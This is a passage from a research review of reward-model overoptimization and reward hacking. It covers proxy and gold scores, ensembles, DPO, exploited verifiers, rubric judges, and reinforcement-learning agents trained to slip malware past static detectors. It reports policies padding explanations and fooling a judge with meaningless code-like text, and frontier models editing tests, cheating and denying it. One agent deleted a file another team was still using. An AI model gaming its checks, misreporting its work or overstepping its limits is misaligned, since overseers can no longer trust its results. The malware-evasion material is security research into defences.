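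Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both very weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may break down once systems can actively manipulate the proxy.

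Developers often try to limit overoptimization with a KL penalty. The policy then maximizes

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without a measurable gain in the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a developer still needs some independent measure of quality to choose λ, just as they would to decide when to stop.

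### Why noise alone cannot cause a decline

Random error in the reward model is enough to make optimization disappointing. Let V be an output's true score, Z the error and U = V + Z the proxy score. An output with a very high U probably has a high V, but it has probably also benefited from a lucky Z. This is *regressional* error. If V and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score of an output with proxy score u is

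E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[Z]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of any increase in the proxy score that is real. If the variance of the true scores is three times that of the errors, the share is three quarters, so an output whose proxy score is 4 points above average will have a true score about 3 points above average. If the two variances are equal, half of the increase is real.

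The fraction stays above zero however large the noise is, as long as true quality varies. A higher proxy score then always means a higher expected true score, so this kind of error can make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. The gold scores did fall, so something else must have caused the drop.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to *extremal* error, which appears when optimization takes the policy outside the range of the training data. Suppose longer answers were always better among the training examples. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will then keep adding words after they stop helping. Gao and colleagues connect regressional error with a lower α and extremal error with β. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since they did not separate the two kinds of error experimentally.

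### When a few outputs get enormous scores

The regressional formula assumes that extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target score, however high, some policy reaches that score on average with a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like.

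In the proof, a tiny fraction of outputs produces the whole gain. For example, suppose the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of the time it produces an output scoring above 1,000. These outputs raise the average score by about 10, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15. If the new policy instead produces an output scoring above a million once in every 100,000 outputs, the average gain is still about 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003.

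This trick fails with a light tail. If the probability of scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two policies each have a KL divergence of about 10, because the required outputs are much rarer to begin with.

If the extreme scores come from errors and true quality has a light tail, a policy of this kind gets an enormous proxy score with essentially no improvement in quality. A KL penalty can't rule it out, because the policy hardly differs from the starting one. But training might not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. A developer could remove the problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would have no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

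Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This result can fail if the errors are not independent of true quality. In one of their examples, the proxy score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero. Nearly all outputs with extremely high proxy scores are then ordinary ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of these outputs' average true score as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the ordinary range, but either way the true score stops improving.

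To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The first model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. The scores from the second, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous on random tokens but light-tailed on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores under Starling. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

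This suggests that heavy tails did not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, though the tests covered different reward models and only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make the answers worse. The example of excessive length would fit this explanation.

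### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with groups of five, all trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways:

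- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among them

The gold model in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the labels to mimic disagreement among human raters. They saw no overoptimization under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples, when they used either the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty. Simple averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles also improved final gold scores by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

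With reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules only reduced overoptimization, and preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited how much the policy improved. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain why the conservative rules worked better. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized their mean, but by only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. Maximizing the mean evidently let the policy exploit whichever members scored too high.

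None of these rules helps if all five reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this happens often. They trained ensembles of reward models on human preferences. In some ensembles, all the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their later training on comparisons. In others, each member started from a language model that the researchers had pretrained separately.

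Twenty-five reward models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but they differed when used for optimization. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n using the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a typical single model. These gains are modest given the cost of pretraining five language models.

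Under reinforcement learning, even the more varied ensembles failed to stop several kinds of gaming:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness came to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained on people's preferences roughly doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post doubled too.
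- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of an error by saying less.

In each case every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble gives useful warnings near its training examples, but that further away its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Non-robust features caused a similar problem in image classification, where models trained for the same task often made the same errors. An ensemble therefore protects much better against errors that arise by chance in one training run than against errors caused by patterns in the shared data.

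### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the same loss that trains a reward model but replaces the score with λ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so an answer counts as better the more the policy has raised its probability relative to π₀. No evaluator scores new outputs during training, so one might expect this to prevent overoptimization.

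*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies were allowed to move further from their starting point, summary quality rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the best results often came after a quarter of the first pass through the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

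Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n law is instead a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence. A curve of that form fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the data don't show which formula is right.

It happens here because the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, initially equally likely, and the data contain two conflicting comparisons of the first two. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. It can give each of them 50 percent, or give each almost nothing and put nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so a policy has plenty of room to do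 this. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial problem that all three methods shift probability to answers outside the data.

Excessive length was again one symptom, especially in the smallest model. Correcting for length changed the shape of the decline but did not prevent it, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too. The fixed target here is the set of comparisons, and a policy can overfit it even when nothing in training resembles a checker.

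### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

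The reasoning uses a simple model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt, the data can't support a gain of more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Separately, a policy with a KL budget of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

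The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3. Under best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, the number of samples can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the returns diminish quickly. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

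To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the peak gold score under best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, log M 99.0 percent, √M 80.3 percent and M 57.1 percent. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), but the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

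In the theoretical model, a comparison gives no information about any answer outside the dataset. A real reward model generalizes to new answers, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on prompts that were not in the training data, so the mathematical limit doesn't strictly apply to the experiments that seem to confirm it. The formula also doesn't describe overoptimization itself, because it gives the best achievable result, which levels off as K grows and never falls. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and instead selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool.

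### Which results rest on synthetic gold models

Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues took their true scores entirely from a larger reward model. The fitted laws, the effects of model size and the KL penalty, the most favourable results for ensembles and the 2026 rule all depend on treating such a model's scores as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues trained on human preferences but measured their results with language models or a larger reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved theorems and examined the scores of real reward models, but did not measure true quality.

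The choice of judge can change the findings. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and a separate language model not trained on those data. Under reinforcement learning, the language model's scores showed more overoptimization than the reward model's. A judge trained on the same data as the proxy probably shares some of its errors and will not penalize a policy for exploiting them. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles could eliminate overoptimization, but they measured it with the same gold model that had labeled the proxies' training data.

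A gold model also leaves out the mistakes of the human raters it replaces. Gao and colleagues point out that raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In their experiments the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the decline they measured came only from the proxy's failure to match them. The fitted laws therefore describe only the exploitation of the reward model's errors, while a policy trained on human comparisons can also exploit the raters' errors.

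## Are hand-written checkers and test suites harder to exploit than learned evaluators?

When a program can check the answers, developers do not need human raters or a learned reward model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program, usually called a verifier, compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. This method has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

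A hand-written checker doesn't learn from raters, so it can't pick up their mistakes. It usually has no gradient for an attacker to follow, and its author can read and correct the code. But it can run without fault and still specify the wrong thing, as the leap-year test file does. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) counts passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

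Professional test suites have the same problem. An audit by Rajan (2026) found that 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, accept an incorrect solution. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites this audit, although it also describes the checkers for mathematics and code as exact.

### An experiment with an exact true score

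The harm from such gaps is hard to measure because developers usually use a proxy when they can't compute the true objective. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of the true objective, but that model makes mistakes of its own. Arunkumar and colleagues instead chose a task small enough for a computer to calculate the true score of every answer.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Ten features describe each request, including the tool, the requester's role and any earlier violations. Each feature has a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a computer can run the gate on all of them.

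The policy writes a short explanation that cites the features behind a decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if it would stop being sufficient without any one of its members. The true score combines two quantities:

- precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
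- recall R, the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best

The score is F₁ = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision, and an explanation cites those three and five others. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 3/8, so its score is about 0.55. An explanation that cites only those three features would score 1.

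Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of the exact evaluator, each modelled on a shortcut that developers take in practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against each version for 150 steps and tracked its true score with the exact evaluator. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 requests to gates that it never saw in training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from runs with different random seeds.

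| Evaluator | Defect | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5 percent | Misreads whether the explanation cites each feature 5 percent of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
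| Noise, 15 percent | The same, 15 percent of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30 percent | The same, 30 percent of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as interchangeable | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

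### Selection error

*Selection error* is the probability that an evaluator scores the worse of two answers higher, with ties counting as half. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it before training any policy. They wrote test explanations for 60 requests, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features, and compared each evaluator's ranking with the true ranking. They measured the judge's selection error separately, on requests to the gates used for training.

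Selection error can be very different from average error. An evaluator that adds 0.2 to every true score has an average error of 0.2 but a selection error of zero, so best-of-n returns the same answers as it would with the exact evaluator. Suppose another evaluator scores nine out of ten answers exactly but gives the highest score to the tenth, which is the worst. Its average error is at most 0.1, but it misranks 9 of the 45 pairs, a selection error of 0.2, and best-of-10 returns the worst answer every time.

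The kind of training used here also depends mostly on rankings. At each step the policy writes eight explanations of the same decision, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each explanation's reward. It then makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If an evaluator adds the same amount to every score, the subtraction removes it.

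### What the policy learned from each evaluator

Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first run, training on the sufficiency check lowered the true score from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy score on the same requests ended at 0.940. The policy had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 over the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 over the second. The explanations' word count didn't increase, so a developer monitoring length would not have noticed the padding.

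The recall-only evaluator used a different formula but had the same effect, with a final proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Arunkumar and colleagues call evaluators like these *optimistic* because, on average, they score explanations above their true value.

The outcome-only evaluator failed in another way. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so whole groups earned the same reward, and subtracting the average left no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The policy didn't exploit the check, but it couldn't learn anything about reasons from it either. The true score fell slightly to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

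Noise did more harm than its rate of 15 percent per feature might suggest, because with ten features the evaluator misreads at least one in about 80 percent of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The true score fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in the other, but the proxy score was even lower, so the policy was better than its proxy score indicated. Without a limit on the size of each training update, the true score in the same condition fell to 0.083.

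Evaluators that mostly kept the ranking intact did no measurable harm, except in one run. The outdated rules, the language-model judge and one of the two runs with coarse categories gave results in the same range as the exact evaluator. The other run with coarse categories lost 0.065, slightly more than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the limit for "harmless".

The outdated rules are harmless only when used as a reward. Removing the most important rule changes the gate's decision on about 10 percent of all possible requests. A developer who used the gate without that rule to block dangerous actions at run time would have a serious problem, even though a policy could learn good explanations from it.

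The judge's result is the most surprising, given how badly learned reward models perform under optimization pressure. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected gaming because the judge's scores were too high at the start of training. But its rankings were mostly right, and the final policy matched those from the exact runs. This was a single run of 150 steps, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. A judge of essay quality can make many more kinds of errors.

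### How well the result holds up

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training, in a simple formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. The fitted value of β was 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for *pessimistic* ones, which score answers too low on average. In the first sufficiency run, u was about 0.55 and the selection error, from the table, was 0.208. The formula then gives a loss of about 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. This run was one of those used to fit β, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

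They then rebuilt the experiment in different software, with two base models and several other changes. The sufficiency check lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the size of the drop did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original experiment and was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new one. They tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for it. The fitted values of β were also much smaller, although the optimistic one was still the larger of the two.

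More preparatory training for one of the base models did increase the damage from the sufficiency check, from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. It also raised the model's initial true score from 0.672 to 0.764. A policy apparently has to be fairly competent before it can exploit this gap. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization, but both of their policies were probably competent enough from the start.

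This suggests measuring an evaluator's selection error before training against it and, if some bias is unavoidable, preferring a strict evaluator to a generous one. The preference for strictness is less certain. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics problems by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting incorrect ones. The two findings could both hold if what matters is whether errors follow a pattern, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error, such as by padding its explanations, but can't learn which wrong answers the evaluator will accept by chance.

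All this evidence comes from small models, one kind of training and a single artificial task, and several of the evaluators had only one run in the original experiment. The exact score can also be a poor measure of a good explanation, even though the computer applies its formula without error. When the researchers tested their policies on real, publicly available access rules, the policy that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, and its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest. Yet its F₁ of 0.779 was the highest, because indiscriminate citation happens to score well on these rules.

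### Written criteria with a learned judge

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers often write a rubric and ask a language model to decide which criteria an answer meets. The rubric is a hand-written specification and the model is a learned evaluator, and either can fail.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two kinds of failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models from different developers scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used to train the policy.

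On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3 percent. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent and wrongly credited 4.8 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues then took the criteria that the judge newly credited over each 25 steps of training and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, which they call the exploitation rate.

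With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent gains were not real. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same increase.

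Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them
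- crediting something that the answer implied but never stated
- crediting an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Judges that apply a written criterion therefore seem to share weaknesses that a better model reduces but does not remove. These weaknesses would also limit the benefit of combining several judges, as shared weaknesses did for ensembles of reward models.

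Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the difference between the two conditions should shrink. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it would have given a developer no reason to stop training.

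Even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, frontier models preferred its answers to the original policy's only when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers. The trained policy covered more of the required points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics of this kind mostly reward the presence of particular content, so a policy can raise its score by adding more of that content. A better judge can't fix this, because the judge is already applying the criteria correctly.

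### An exploited verifier and its repair

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that a policy exploited during training and that its developers then repaired. Gaia2 is a benchmark for AI agents that work in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes the simulation with a list that human annotators prepared. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly. For free text, such as the content of the reply, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.

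When Froger and colleagues used the first version of this verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it on tasks that ask it to look something up. These tasks have only one action to check, the final message to the user, so the verdict depends heavily on the language-model judge. The policy filled its messages with increasingly complex code-like text that told the user nothing, and the judge accepted them. The researchers then added a check on message style to every task. They report that this prevented further gaming in later experiments, but they give no rates from before or after.

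The published verifier agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 records of agents' work, and 99 percent of the records it accepted were correct. A language model judging alone agreed on only 72 percent, and just 53 percent of the records it accepted were correct, so the exact checks clearly help. But the records came from ordinary runs of various models on the benchmark, not from a policy trained on the verifier's verdicts.

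In Gaia2, the policy exploited the learned judge but not the exact checks. In the access-gate experiment, it gamed two hand-written formulas, while the learned judge did no harm. Whether the evaluator is hand-written or learned seems to matter less than whether the policy can reach an answer that the evaluator ranks too high. Hand-written rules make this easier to investigate, because a developer can tell from the formula that padding will go unpunished.

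### Searching for programs

A search can exploit a coded evaluator without training a policy. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, scores each version with an evaluator that the user supplies, and builds on the best ones. Because the evaluator stays fixed while the search tries very many candidates, the search is likely to find even a rare loophole eventually.

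Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guidance page for AlphaEvolve users, describes three risks. The search may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the rest. It may break a constraint if the penalty is smaller than the gain from the violation. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return an artificially high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data.

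Only the last of these involves an evaluator that malfunctions. In the other two, the evaluator correctly computes an objective that the user didn't intend. Suppose a scheduling program earns a point for each job it completes and loses w points for each rule it breaks. If breaking one rule lets it complete ten more jobs, the highest-scoring schedule breaks the rule whenever w is less than 10.

For constraints, the guidance recommends making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid. That statement may influence what the language models propose, but it doesn't change the score. If a constraint must always hold, it would be better to have the evaluator reject any program that breaks it, as the guidance does with programs that contain forbidden commands.

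Google Cloud also recommends checking that the search hasn't changed code outside its permitted area, running each program twice to confirm that the output is the same, and treating a suspiciously fast result as a sign that the program has stored the answer. It advises using the same random numbers in every evaluation so that luck can't raise a score. A program can then become tuned to those numbers, which is a good reason to follow Google Cloud's further advice and test the winning programs on held-out data. These measures are sensible and take little effort, but most address loopholes that somebody has already thought of. The page gives no figures for how often each problem occurs.

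### Opportunity and propensity

The gaps in a checker determine a policy's opportunities to cheat, but how often it takes them depends on its training. Researchers often study this behavior under the name *reward hacking*, which usually covers both gaming and tampering.

Capable models sometimes cheat even though nobody has trained them against the evaluator. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audit agent benchmarks for exploitable flaws and write that frontier models cheat without any overfitting. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates frontier models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. METR concluded that the models understood the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five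 frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Fakti.bg's report on the tracker gives 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate it lists.

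Since the scenarios offer every model similar opportunities, most of this difference must come from the models. But the figures cover more than gaming in the narrow sense. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

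The numbers also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11 percent, compared with its 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker. The next best model on CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 percent of the time, and Grok 78 percent. Developers can use these figures to compare models on the same test, but not to predict how often a model will cheat on a new task.

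Cheating also distorts comparisons of ability. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that a benchmark with loopholes effectively penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions. It argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended.

More tests may not be the best way to catch the behaviour. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that let them easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. A language-model judge was very good at recognizing clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. On another coding benchmark, GSO, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* classifies 30 percent of recent frontier models' solutions as reward hacks, using repeated verdicts from GPT-5. The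 benchmark's correctness tests caught many of these, and the learned evaluator caught others that the tests missed. The agents weren't training against the judge, though, and the Gaia2 policy shows that an agent that does can learn to exploit it.

A model that rarely cheats can come to cheat more often if developers train it against a checker with loopholes. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8 percent of its attempts at a task, and the trainer samples attempts in groups of eight. About 6 percent of groups will contain at least one cheating attempt, or roughly nine groups over 150 training steps with one group each. If cheating scores better than the honest attempts in the same group, each of those steps makes cheating more likely. If honest attempts score just as well, training doesn't favor cheating, so loopholes are most dangerous on tasks that the model can't yet do properly.

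The habit may spread beyond the task where the model learned it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

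## What happens when the evaluator answers only yes or no, as malware detectors do?

A policy can learn from a graded score whether a change helped, even when the output still fails. Antivirus products usually give less feedback. Many use *static detection*, which judges a file from its contents without running it, and report only whether the file looks malicious or benign. The alternative, running the file in a protected environment and watching what it does, is slower and uses more resources. A static detector can block a malicious program before it has done anything. According to *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022), a study from the telecoms company Orange, static detection is also often the only protection on a user's own device.

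Like a run-time gate, a static detector either allows a file or blocks it. The vendor installs the same version on many machines, and it doesn't change until the next update. An attacker with a copy can test a large number of files on it, even without knowing how it classifies them. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often do something similar with public scanning services. They search against a fixed evaluator by hand, submitting early versions of a program, reading the results and revising the code until no scanner detects it.

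No static detector can classify every possible file correctly. Vendors also have to avoid blocking legitimate files, which far outnumber malicious ones on most computers, so they tend to set a high threshold for a "malicious" verdict and accept that some malware will get through.

### An agent that learns from one bit

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the first agent trained to get working Windows programs past a detector that answers only yes or no. The detector was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 malicious and benign files. It caught about 90 percent of malware and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of legitimate files.

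In each round, the agent started with a malicious file and chose from a set of changes meant to leave the program working as before. The detector gave a verdict after each change. A "benign" verdict earned 10 points and ended the round, while a "malicious" verdict earned nothing. The agent failed if it got no "benign" verdict within ten changes. It could make 50,000 changes in total during training.

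Anderson and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of four collections of malware. They tested each agent on 200 files that neither it nor the detector had seen, counting only files that the detector had caught in their original form. For comparison, they also applied randomly chosen changes to the files.

| Collection | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
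| VirusShare (mixed malware) | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Training made very little difference. Even the largest gap, 3 points on ransomware, is about one standard error with 200 files. But the agent tended to succeed in fewer steps. On Virut, its median successful evasion took 4 changes, compared with 5.5 for random choice. It may have learned so little partly because it was rarely rewarded. Depending on the collection, only 1.2 to 4.9 percent of the changes it made in training led to an evasion.

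These rates understate how much malware gets through, because they leave out the files that the detector already misses. If it caught 90 percent of the VirusShare files and the agent got 24 percent of those through, about 32 percent of all the files would pass. An attacker also needs only one success, and someone with twenty different files, each with an independent 10 percent chance of evading the detector, would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through.

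The rates are also too high because, in the experiment, the agent's description of each file overlapped with the detector's features. The attack does not require any knowledge of those features, and Anderson and colleagues expected the overlap to produce better results than an attacker would get in practice.

The altered files also didn't always work. When the researchers ran ten evasive files from the VirusShare collection, only eight executed properly. Quertier and colleagues cite a later check by Song and colleagues, who found that more than 60 percent of the files altered with Anderson's toolkit were corrupted. A program that no longer runs is harmless, so calling it benign isn't an error that matters. The real evasion rate would be about 19 percent if a fifth of the evasive VirusShare files were broken, and under 10 percent if 60 percent were.

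### Gradients, scores and single bits

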